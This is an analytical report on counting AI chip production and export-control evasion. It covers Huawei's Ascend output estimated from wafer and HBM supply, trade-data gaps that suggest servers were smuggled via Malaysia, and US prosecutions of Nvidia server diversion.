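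Outside estimates provide a second check. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 packaging wafers in 2024, and Epoch AI estimated 187,000. Their figures for Google in 2025 differ more, with JP Morgan at 96,000 wafers and Epoch AI at 81,000, though JP Morgan's figure covers all of Broadcom's customers. Close agreement between estimates is reassuring, but analysts read the same trade press and may repeat its mistakes.

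Even when both counts are right, they can differ because chips take time to make and sell. Epoch AI assumes that a designer uses packaging and memory about eight weeks before the sale, and logic wafers about ten. Spending on components grew 5.4-fold between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, or about 16% every eight weeks. An analyst who compared one quarter's inputs with the same quarter's sales would therefore find a gap of about that size even if no chips were missing. Companies' fiscal years also end at different times, Nvidia's in late January and Broadcom's around the start of November. These timing differences make annual totals more reliable than quarterly ones.

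Unsold chips cause a larger difference. When the US government blocked the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Companies value inventory at what it cost to make, which was roughly $3,000 for an H20, so the write-off covered 600,000 to 700,000 chips. An analyst who divided by the selling price would have found fewer than 200,000. Those H20s used up wafers and memory but never appeared in revenue. At the end of 2025, Nvidia was also holding 700,000 H200s that had not appeared in revenue. Together, these unsold chips came to about 1.3 million, compared with the 4.5 million that Nvidia sold that year.

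A gap between the counts can be informative. In the last quarter of 2024, 36% of the world's HBM, worth about $2.65 billion, went to buyers other than the four American designers. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped around 7 million stacks to Chinese companies in December alone, just before US controls on memory took effect. The share going to other buyers fell to 15% the next quarter.

### The dies that Huawei got from TSMC

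Chips from some Chinese companies are easy to count. Cambricon, for example, is publicly listed, and its 2025 annual report gives 117,436 units sold. Epoch AI excluded the small chips for other devices and arrived at about 110,000 AI chips, or roughly 29,000 H100e. Huawei publishes no such figure, and estimates of its output vary widely. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected 805,000 Ascend chips and the brokerage Bernstein projected 700,000, while the US Commerce Department gave a figure of only 200,000. Epoch AI settled on 800,000, equal to 530,000 H100e, and suggests that the department's figure may have covered only chips made entirely in China.

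Many of Huawei's chips were not made entirely in China. In the autumn of 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC, which US controls were supposed to prevent Huawei from obtaining. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese design company. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and in November the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping its more advanced AI chips to China, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). Huawei, TSMC and Sophgo have all denied breaking the rules.

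SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei obtained 2.9 million dies this way. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025) cites a lower figure of more than 2 million from the think tank CSIS. The input method can be used to roughly check both figures. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through Sophgo, which is 50,000 wafers at an assumed $10,000 each. About 80 dies of 665 mm², the size in Huawei's 910C, fit on a wafer, so 50,000 wafers would hold 4 million dies, including defective ones. A yield of 72% would give 2.9 million good dies. A total of 2 million would mean a yield of 50%, which is low for a process that TSMC had run for years. The higher figure therefore looks more likely, unless Sophgo paid well above $10,000 a wafer.

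There are fewer accelerators than dies because a 910B contains one die and a 910C contains two. SemiAnalysis estimated that the 2.9 million dies were enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs.

### Huawei's memory shortage

Huawei's main Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, can also make processor dies. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have capacity for nearly 50,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025. Even a tenth of that, at a yield of only 30%, would supply about 1.4 million dies of the 910C's size in a year. Memory is much scarcer, so it limits how many chips Huawei can make.

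Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks before the controls began, and that 80% went to Huawei. It then calculates how many were left at the start of 2026, given that a 910B uses four stacks, a 910C uses eight, and about a fifth of packages fail.

- Huawei's share of the stockpile: 13 million × 0.8 = 10.4 million stacks
- Used by the end of 2025: (300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million stacks
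- Left for 2026: 2.8 million stacks, enough for 2.8 million × 0.8 ÷ 8 = 280,000 910Cs

The remainder depends heavily on the starting figures. Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report* reports that SemiAnalysis counted 11.4 million stacks from Samsung. With that figure, only about 150,000 910Cs would be left. If Huawei received 90% of the 13 million instead of 80%, it could make about 410,000.

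Epoch AI adds another 150,000 910Cs because smuggled memory used in 2025 left part of the stockpile unused. Its full estimate for 2026 is below, with each row's computing power calculated from the chips' rated speeds.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory than HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
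| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Over the same year, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips, totaling 23 million H100e. Huawei's share is just under 4%, or at most 6% using the extremes of the confidence intervals. More than 40% of Huawei's computing power depends on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of that memory to run out during 2026.

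The total is less certain than its parts suggest. Half of the units are 950PRs, and that number comes from a press report of Huawei's own target, so it is unsurprising that the total matches the 1.5 million chips Huawei reportedly expects to ship. Epoch AI bases its smuggling estimate on unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls it highly speculative.

### The case for a higher figure

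Forecasters have underestimated Huawei before. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (September 2025) predicted that output could fall to about 300,000 chips in 2026 unless smuggled or Chinese HBM filled the gap. Huawei instead designed the 950PR to work without HBM. A production limit calculated from the supply of inputs applies only to the chip designs the analyst considered.

Epoch AI's assumptions about timing also lower its estimate. It assumes that Chinese memory capacity reaches forecast levels only in December and that it takes five months to get from the start of a memory wafer to a finished chip. Together, these assumptions cut the estimated number of 950DTs with Chinese HBM by three quarters. Without them, Huawei's total would rise to about 1.2 million H100e, or 5% of Nvidia's.

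Huawei is planning for faster growth. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company has brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, though it admits that supply cannot keep up with demand. Huawei also plans to present its own HBM design, with twice the data-pin density of the memory that Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce (TechNode, *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix*, 2026), but a design does not show that a factory can make the memory in quantity.

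Huawei's output also looks smaller relative to Nvidia's when measured in arithmetic speed than in memory bandwidth. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its 2026 output would be about 0.5% of Nvidia's in arithmetic speed but 1.4% in memory bandwidth, which matters more for much inference work. But Huawei's software is less mature, so its customers probably get a smaller share of the rated speed.

None of this brings Huawei close to Nvidia. To reach 10% of Nvidia's 2026 computing power, Huawei would have to make about 4.5 million Ascend 950s, three times Epoch AI's estimate for all its chips. The Council on Foreign Relations assumed Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, which it considered very aggressive, and still found that Huawei would have only 4% of Nvidia's computing power in the first year and 2% in the second. The share falls because Nvidia is making more chips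 and faster ones. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM alone would support about 1 million H100e in 2028. Smuggling in ten times that much memory as well would raise the total to about 11 million, still only 11% of Nvidia's output.

### What evidence would narrow the range

Huawei's revenue projection suggests that the estimate of 1.5 million chips may be slightly too high. The company expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. That averages $8,000 per chip. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT sells for around $20,000, so the 320,000 950DTs would bring in $6.4 billion and leave less than $5,000 for each of the other chips. That looks low, since Cambricon's weaker chip sold for about $8,500 in 2025. Either the 950DT is cheaper than Epoch AI thinks, or Huawei will sell fewer than 1.5 million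 chips, or orders have grown since it made the projection. A few confirmed contract prices would do much to show which explanation is right.

Analysts also need to know whether a reported plan refers to dies or to chips. Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips* relays a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned up to 1.6 million Ascend dies for 2026. With two dies in each package, that would be up to about 800,000 chips, or about half the 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate.

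Production times limit how much a late expansion could raise the 2026 total. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to make from the start of its wafer, compared with three months for comparable TSMC processes, according to The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China’s AI Chip Market*. Chips from wafers that SMIC started after April 2026 would therefore not be finished until 2027.

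The memory inside the 950DT would be the most useful evidence. Epoch AI assumes that Chinese factories supply three-quarters of these chips, but *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found in late November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named its supplier. A laboratory could take apart several 950DTs from different months to identify who made the memory and perhaps how old it was. If all of them contained Chinese HBM, that would mean China had begun making it in volume and Huawei's output could keep growing. If the HBM was foreign, that would mean Huawei still depended on old stock or smuggling, and tighter enforcement could reduce its output.

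## Following shipments through customs, procurement and company records

When a server leaves Taiwan, the exporter files a customs declaration, and the importer files another when it arrives. These declarations cover more of the chip trade than any investigator could observe directly. But governments designed them to collect duties, so they are poorly suited to identifying AI chips.

### What a customs record contains

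A customs declaration lists the sender, receiver, product code, a short description, quantity, weight, value, country of origin, destination and date. Most governments keep individual declarations confidential and publish only monthly totals by product code and partner country. These totals omit the company names and descriptions, which are the best evidence of what was shipped. For a few countries, including Vietnam and India, commercial vendors sell records of individual shipments.

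The product codes belong to the Harmonized System, an international list of codes whose first six digits mean the same thing everywhere. Countries add their own digits after these, so comparisons between countries can usually use only the first six, and no six-digit code is reserved for AI chips. Nvidia classifies its servers under one code and its accelerators under another, according to Tom's Hardware. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), a summary from a trade-data site, uses two other codes as rough stand-ins for the same goods.

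| Code | Official scope | Use in tracking AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units of computers | Nvidia's code for servers |
| 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories | Nvidia's code for accelerators and graphics cards |
| 8471.80 | Other computer units | OEC's stand-in for servers |
| 8542.31 | Processor and controller chips | OEC's stand-in for AI chips |

All four codes include many other products. Countries imported $304 billion of goods under 8542.31 in 2023, while Nvidia's data-centre revenue over roughly the same period was $47.5 billion. Most of the rest were chips for phones, cars and other machines.

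Trade figures also count a chip again each time it crosses a border. Hong Kong is the largest importer in OEC's chip figures because so many chips pass through it on their way elsewhere. Correct figures can therefore look odd. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025) points out that South Korea, one of the world's main chipmaking countries, buys more chips from the United States than it sells there.

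### Separating AI servers from other computers

Analysts can narrow a broad code by dividing value by weight. The prices and weights below are round figures for typical products.

| Product | Price | Weight | Value per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | $800 | 2 kg | $400 |
| Ordinary server | $10,000 | 25 kg | $400 |
| Server with eight H100s | $300,000 | 130 kg | $2,300 |
| Single H100 card | $30,000 | 1.2 kg | $25,000 |

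Value per unit works in a similar way and can give a rough estimate of the mix when a monthly total combines AI servers with ordinary ones:

AI share of units = (average value − ordinary value) ÷ (AI value − ordinary value)

Suppose the servers in one month's trade are worth $40,000 on average. With the prices above, AI servers would make up about 10% of the units but 78% of the value. This estimate depends on the assumed price of $10,000 for an ordinary server, but one with a lot of memory can cost several times that. An analyst who ignored this would wrongly conclude that some ordinary servers were AI servers.

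Unit value can also expose a false description. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that in June 2026 officers seized 72 servers that the sender had declared as "computer components". The shipment's value of S$16.7 million comes to about S$232,000 per server, far too much for an ordinary machine. But customs would see that figure in advance only if the smuggler declared the true value, and someone who lies about the contents may well lie about the price too.

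A shipment's route and timing give further clues. AI servers usually travel by air because they lose value quickly. A server bought for a Malaysian data centre should stay in Malaysia for years, so one that leaves within days of arriving needs an explanation.

Records of single shipments allow much closer checks than monthly totals because they can name the sender and receiver. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an investigative group, used such records to identify six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060 in total, to two Chinese companies. In one case, the sender was Etron Vietnam Technologies and the receiver was Suzhou Etron Technologies, and the shared name suggested that the two firms were linked.

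### The gap between Malaysia's and China's figures

Every legal shipment between two countries should appear twice, as an export in one country's figures and an import in the other's. Comparing the two figures is called mirror statistics. Economists have long used it to look for tax evasion and hidden capital flows. It also works for restricted goods if one party has more reason than the other to hide the trade.

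Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, written for Epoch AI in September 2026, applied the method to servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

gap = $3.8 billion − $0.6 billion = $3.2 billion

China's figure is more than six times Malaysia's. If the missing goods were all $300,000 servers with eight H100-class chips each, the gap would equal about 10,700 servers, or 85,000 chips.

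Smuggled servers can show up in Chinese statistics because the restriction is American, and a Chinese importer does not break Chinese law merely by bringing in a server that Washington has banned. The importer also needs customs papers to reclaim value-added tax. The exporter in Malaysia has good reason to hide the shipment, because it could face American penalties and, since Malaysia introduced a permit requirement in 2025, Malaysian ones.

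### Could the gap be innocent?

Mirror figures almost never match exactly, even for goods that nobody smuggles, partly because import values usually include freight and insurance, which export values leave out. Air freight adds only a small percentage to the price of an expensive server. Even a generous allowance of 10% for these costs would raise Malaysia's $0.6 billion to only $0.66 billion, explaining about 2% of the gap.

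Shipping time explains little more of the gap. Goods that leave in December may arrive in January, but over two years this affects only shipments at the start and end of the period. If every server took a month to arrive, about a twenty-fourth of the trade would fall into the wrong period, or roughly $0.16 billion, which is 5% of the gap.

Misclassification could explain much more of the gap. An exporter might honestly enter a server as computer parts while the Chinese importer enters it as a processing unit. To test this, an analyst can add up the trade each country records under all the plausible codes. If Malaysia's recorded exports of computer parts to China exceed China's recorded imports of them from Malaysia by about $3.2 billion, the two countries have recorded the same servers under different codes.

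That would still not settle whether the exporters chose the wrong code on purpose. The servers seized in June 2026 had a false description of this kind. So did a $12.2 million shipment of servers that Malaysia intercepted later in the year, which the sender had described as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Both shipments were travelling between Asian countries. They came after the period that Juniewicz studied, so they show that the method exists but not that it produced the gap. Honest differences in coding should also have produced a gap before the US controls of October 2022, whereas smuggling should have widened it afterwards.

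Re-exports are harder to rule out. Under international guidelines, countries should count goods that they import and then sell abroad, but not goods that merely pass through. If servers were moved between planes in Kuala Lumpur without formally entering Malaysia, its statisticians could correctly omit them. That would explain the gap in the figures, but it would not make the shipments legal, because restricted chips need an American licence to enter China whatever route they take.

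The rules on country of origin are the most serious complication. China, like most countries, attributes an import to the place where it was made or last substantially changed. Malaysia attributes an export to the last destination the exporter knows of. If a Malaysian factory sells a server it has assembled to a trader in Hong Kong, who sends it on to Shenzhen, Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong and China records an import from Malaysia. The two countries' figures then differ even though both are accurate. Malaysia does assemble servers, so this must account for some of the $3.2 billion. Its recorded server exports to Hong Kong and Singapore set a rough upper limit on how much.

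Under the same rules, the comparison will miss some smuggling. A server made in Taiwan and sent through Malaysia should appear in China's figures as Taiwanese. It would widen the Malaysian gap only if the importer declared Malaysia as the origin. Servers that stop in Hong Kong are missing too, because Hong Kong keeps its own trade statistics.

Freight and timing together explain less than a tenth of the gap. Coding and origin could explain a large part of it, and many of the servers may be ordinary machines that anyone can lawfully sell to China. Large-scale smuggling is still a likely explanation, because the gap is large and exporters have a motive to hide the trade. But the value of what passed through Malaysia could be higher or lower than $3.2 billion. Average unit values from the Chinese records would improve the estimate most, because they would show whether the servers were expensive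 enough to contain AI chips.

### Taiwan's exports to Malaysia in 2025

Trade figures for the previous leg, from Taiwan to Malaysia, attracted attention a year earlier. Malaysia's imports of what the press called GPUs from Taiwan were worth $4.877 billion in 2024 and $6.45 billion in the first four months of 2025, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). April's $2.74 billion was nearly seven times the monthly average for 2024. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* reported a much larger percentage increase because it compared April with 2023, when the trade was tiny.

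Both reports trace back to one user of the social network X, who had collected the numbers from Taiwan's public trade data. Those data use broad headings and have no "GPU" category, so that label was the user's interpretation. TrendForce also gives $2.401 billion for Taiwan's March exports of "computer systems" to Malaysia, but this figure probably covers a wider group of products. It cannot belong to the same series, because January's $1.12 billion, February's roughly $0.6 billion and April's $2.74 billion leave only about $2 billion for March.

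The increase is too large to be noise, although monthly figures vary widely. For example, the Federal Reserve's measure of world AI-related imports fell by 17% between January and February 2022.

Malaysia was building data centres very quickly at the time. It had attracted more than $25 billion of investment in them over the previous 18 months, according to The Decoder's *US aims to stop Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. Taiwan's shipments from January 2024 to April 2025 came to $11.3 billion, and chips and servers are usually the largest cost of an AI data centre. The new data centres could therefore have used everything Taiwan shipped, if investors actually spent the money and spent much of it on AI.

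Transshipment to China would have produced the same increase. Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said in an interview reported by Fortune (2025) that American officials had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. They wanted to be sure that servers reached their stated destination and did not "suddenly move to another ship".

Another possible explanation is that buyers in Malaysia wanted to take delivery before 15 May 2025, when a worldwide US licence requirement was due to take effect, even if they had nowhere to install the machines yet. The US government dropped the requirement that month.

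Juniewicz's comparison suggests that most of the servers did not go on to China as recorded imports from Malaysia. The $3.2 billion gap would be only 28% of the $11.3 billion even if it consisted entirely of servers from Taiwan, and it covers eight more months of trade than the $11.3 billion does. The rest of the servers may have stayed in Malaysia, gone to other countries or entered China under a different label.

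Electricity use could help settle the matter. At $300,000 for an eight-chip server, $6.45 billion would buy about 170,000 chips, which would draw roughly 260 megawatts if they were running. A Malaysian power company could report whether demand from its data centres rose by close to that amount in the following year, but not who was renting the machines. Chinese companies can use chips that stay in Malaysia, and customs figures do not record that use.

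### From trade flows to national shares

Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, which Lucio Melito and Juniewicz introduced in October 2026, uses global trade records to estimate where AI chips have ended up. It combines customs data with domestic production figures, because a Huawei chip made and used in China never crosses a border. This gives the split cited earlier of 72% for the United States and about 10% for China.

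An estimate of this kind rests on a simple balance for each country:

chips that stay = domestic production + imports − exports

The calculation is harder in dollars. Suppose a Taiwanese company sends $10 million of boards to a factory in Mexico, which builds them into servers and sells the servers to an American company for $12 million. Adding up all imports gives $22 million, which counts the chips twice. Subtracting exports from imports removes the double count but gives Mexico net imports of minus $2 million, because its factory added value. The analyst first has to convert each flow into chips or computing power, which requires a price for each model and a guess at which models were in each shipment.

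The United States is so far ahead that plausible price errors would not change the ranking. China's share is more sensitive to error. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's computing power, so a count that missed all of them would put China's total about a third too low. A national share also shows only where the hardware is, not who owns it or uses it remotely.

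### Purchases by Chinese universities

Chinese public institutions publish many of their tenders and contract awards, and these sometimes specify the chip.

C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reviewed more than 100,000 of these documents with *The New York Times* in 2024 and found 12 state-affiliated entities that had bought restricted Nvidia chips after the controls began. Its September 2026 report, *Covert Compute*, combined Chinese government records with Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. C4ADS (2026) found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts with companies that lacked the relevant credentials.

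That comes to about $30,000 per chip, close to the normal price of an H100 outside China. Smuggling does not seem to have raised the price much, unless the contracts hid part of the cost in other items.

Other searches have turned up similar purchases. OECD's *Chinese Military-Linked Universities Acquire Restricted AI Servers Despite US Export Controls* (2026) describes four universities, two with military links, that obtained Supermicro servers with A100 chips. WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese businesses, found that Tsinghua University awarded contracts for A100s, H100s and RTX 5090s between November 2025 and May 2026.

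A contract is good evidence that an institution wanted a chip and found someone willing to supply it. It does not prove delivery, and it rarely shows when or how the chip entered China. The date of entry matters most for the A100, which Nvidia sold there legally until the autumn of 2022. A university that buys one today may be getting a second-hand chip that was in the country before the rules changed.

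Chinese procurement records conceal some purchasers' names, which according to The Wire China generally indicates a sensitive organisation under state control. Private companies such as the big internet firms use far more chips than universities do, but they don't have to publish their purchases.

### Tracing shipments and owners

C4ADS also identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, a little less than the price of one server with eight H100s. This suggests the chips moved in many small consignments, but larger ones may have had vaguer descriptions that a search for chip names would miss.

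Company records help show who is behind a shipment. An investigator starts with the name on a customs record or contract, looks up its directors and shareholders in the official register, and repeats the search for each shareholder that is itself a company. Shared addresses, phone numbers and directors can connect firms that claim to be independent. C4ADS traced the ownership of Megaspeed, the Singapore-based importer, this way and found owners who may have ties to China. Such ties can be hard to confirm because ownership chains often pass through countries that do not publish shareholders' names.

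An online advertisement can give investigators the name of a first company to trace. In WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, Bethany Allen describes how Runli Tech, a reseller in the Chinese city of Foshan, offered 80 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips on Telegram in October 2026. The seller said the servers were in Malaysia and would go to Hong Kong and then to Russia or elsewhere. Allen matched the seller to a registered Chinese company and found trade records of its earlier shipments of semiconductors and servers to Russian firms. These records make the offer more credible, but a broker can advertise goods it does not have, and several brokers may advertise the same batch.

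If those 80 servers exist, they hold 640 chips, probably more than all the chips in C4ADS's contracts and shipments. At $30,000 per chip, the $13.4 million of shipments would be about 450 chips, and the university purchases add 56, for a total of about 500. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e is over a thousand times either total.

Estimating the total number of diverted chips from C4ADS's cases would require knowing what fraction of them appear by name in a public record. Nobody knows that fraction, and it surely differs between a careless university supplier and a professional smuggler. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the volume. The cases are much better evidence about routes, because a few well-documented shipments can show that a route exists and which companies use it, though not which route carries the most chips. Vietnam and India may appear in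 the cases partly because their shipment records are easy to buy.

### What confidential export filings add

Governments can see the individual declarations behind the published totals. Companies exporting from the United States file Electronic Export Information, which the Census Bureau must keep confidential. It lists the exporter, any intermediate recipient and the final recipient. For restricted goods, it also includes the licence number and the export-control classification, which has separate entries for advanced AI chips and the servers that contain them. Officials can therefore identify AI chips without inferring them from weight or price.

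BIS can also use the filings for checks that public totals do not allow. It can compare the quantity shipped under a licence with the quantity it approved, or search for a recipient that first appeared last month and has already ordered $100 million of servers. A false name in a filing will still go undetected if nobody verifies it.

Their main weakness is coverage. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and on to China never leaves an American port, so nobody files the American form, even though US rules apply to the chips inside. The US government has to ask the companies or the other governments for the records. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* devotes a section to how existing laws make it difficult to collect detailed data on smuggling. Malaysia's permit requirement should help, since exporters who obey it tell the government what they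 are sending and where, and customs officers can look for shipments that don't match a permit.

The H200s licensed for China should be the easiest chips to follow. They have to pass through an American laboratory, so each consignment should produce an export filing when it leaves the United States. BIS could add up the chips in those filings and compare the total with the 600,000 H200s reportedly in Hong Kong. If the total were far lower, either the press report would be wrong or the chips would have arrived by another route.

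## How diverted chips have been discovered

Trade records can show that servers went missing between two countries, but investigators have usually needed a person who noticed something to catch a particular diversion, such as a compliance officer who doubted an order or a tipster with copies of the emails. Much of the public detail comes from American criminal cases. An indictment contains only what prosecutors believe they can prove, and a guilty plea establishes guilt only for the defendant who enters it.

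### Supermicro's customer in Southeast Asia

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the server maker Supermicro: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The Justice Department's press release, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, describes the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang had executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, order servers with restricted Nvidia chips. Supermicro shipped the servers to Taiwan and then to Company-1, whose papers described it as the end user. A logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China.

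The orders were suspiciously large for the buyer, Company-1. By the last quarter of Supermicro's 2024 fiscal year, it was Supermicro's eleventh most profitable customer worldwide and brought in about $99.7 million that quarter, according to CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*. Over 2024 and 2025 it bought about $2.5 billion of servers. At $300,000 for a server with eight chips, that is roughly 8,300 servers and 67,000 chips, which would draw about 100 megawatts. Few companies have the data-centre space for that many servers, and one that did could easily prove it.

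Supermicro's compliance staff had doubts, evidently with good reason. As the orders grew, they put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang, both senior colleagues, are accused of deceiving them and working to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, which made it look as if Company-1 had room for the servers.

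Prosecutors allege that servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, the only period for which they put a value on what arrived there. The $2.5 billion in most headlines is the value of the servers Company-1 bought, and the Justice Department alleges only that "massive quantities" of them were diverted. At the same assumed price, $510 million would buy 1,700 servers. In another version of the announcement, the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, an FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers", which would match the $510 million only if each server cost more than half a million dollars. Servers with the newer B200 chips do cost more, but without a published list of models, nobody outside the case can reliably convert the dollar value into a number of chips.

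Those weeks were also the last before the worldwide licence requirement was due to start on 15 May 2025. Lawful buyers had reason to hurry too, so a rush of orders would not have looked odd in itself.

In August 2025, Supermicro audited a warehouse rented by Company-1. Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone and that the warehouse contained non-working replicas. They say the defendants staged thousands of replicas in all and reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. Before that inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker putting labels and serial numbers on the replicas. Sun then made false statements to the inspecting officer in December 2025, according to the indictment as reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Replicas can pass an inspection that checks only boxes and serial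 numbers, but not one that requires the servers to run a computation.

The scheme allegedly began around October 2023, more than two years before the arrests. Charges came ten months after the $510 million in shipments. In its announcement, the Justice Department did not say what first led investigators to Company-1.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026 and will be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that Liaw's trial, first planned for November, will now start in March 2027. The delay followed the defence's disclosure that a grand jury had subpoenaed Supermicro. Supermicro is not a defendant and said in August that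 its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme. Sun's plea makes it hard to dispute that there was a conspiracy, but no court has yet tested the dollar figures or the case against Liaw.

In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors also indicted nine people for allegedly helping to forge documents to hide illegal server exports to China, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), which quotes a report by Ars Technica. The nine reportedly include two employees of the server maker Supermicro and a senior manager at the chip designer Nvidia. If the charges are true, smugglers had help from inside both companies.

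### An order that failed

In a smaller case, company checks worked as intended. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* describes how a distributor in Georgia ordered 232 servers from a Californian server maker for $61.8 million, or about $266,000 each. CRN inferred from the model number on the purchase order that the maker was probably Supermicro. The declared customer was a company in Thailand.

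In January 2024, the server maker's staff objected that nobody from the Thai company was on the emails about its order, and that one person on them ran a firm in Hong Kong. That firm supposedly sold fitness electronics and would be unlikely to need hundreds of AI servers. Nvidia, which also had to vet the buyer, was suspicious. The server maker put the order on hold and refunded the deposit. In April, the distributor asked for 500 H100s and named a different Thai company as the end user. According to Nvidia, the group never obtained any of its chips.

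BIS had meanwhile received an anonymous email in early 2024 with screenshots of the group's correspondence. In February 2026, border officers at Newark airport stopped one of the men and detained his phone. It contained a group chat in which, prosecutors allege, the Hong Kong businessman wrote "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA". The three men were in custody by the end of March. The charges are unproven, but the messages are important evidence about intent. A distributor can plausibly say that it believed a false end-user certificate, but that claim is much harder to defend if it had been told not to mention China.

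This was the only one of the well-documented cases in which a supplier refused the whole order. The supplier became suspicious within weeks of the purchase order, about two years before the arrests. If the government had been the only safeguard, the servers could have reached China long before then.

### Domestic sales and third countries

A supplier has less to examine if the buyer claims to be American. In a Texas case, a man named Hsu admitted in a plea agreement that he had initially agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from Lenovo for about $160 million through a company called Hao Global. The Wire China quotes Lenovo's reply that this was "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer who had falsified its identity and paperwork. Export checks focus on where goods are going, and the paperwork showed these chips staying in the United States. The price, about $23,000 per chip,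 was slightly below the usual range, so it would not have raised suspicion either.

Other cases have also involved domestic buyers. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges against four people, all living in the United States, for conspiring to send Nvidia chips to China. Fortune (2026) reports that law enforcement disrupted two alleged attempts, involving ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s, which the government now wants to keep. These are among the few chips in any of the cases that the authorities could count and hold.

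Prosecutors outside the United States may be able to prove fraud by showing that a buyer lied to its supplier, even if they don't know where the servers went. Intelligence analysts still have to find that out. In early 2025, Singapore opened a fraud investigation into servers that companies there had sent to Malaysia. Its law minister, K. Shanmugam, said the servers might contain Nvidia chips but that nobody knew for certain whether Malaysia was their final destination, according to Fortune (2025). Singapore asked Malaysia and the United States for help.

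### Trackers hidden in shipments

Citing two people with direct knowledge, Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips that they thought likely to be diverted to China. People in the supply chain also told Reuters about trackers in shipments of Dell and Supermicro servers. Most were in the packaging, but in one 2024 shipment some were inside the servers.

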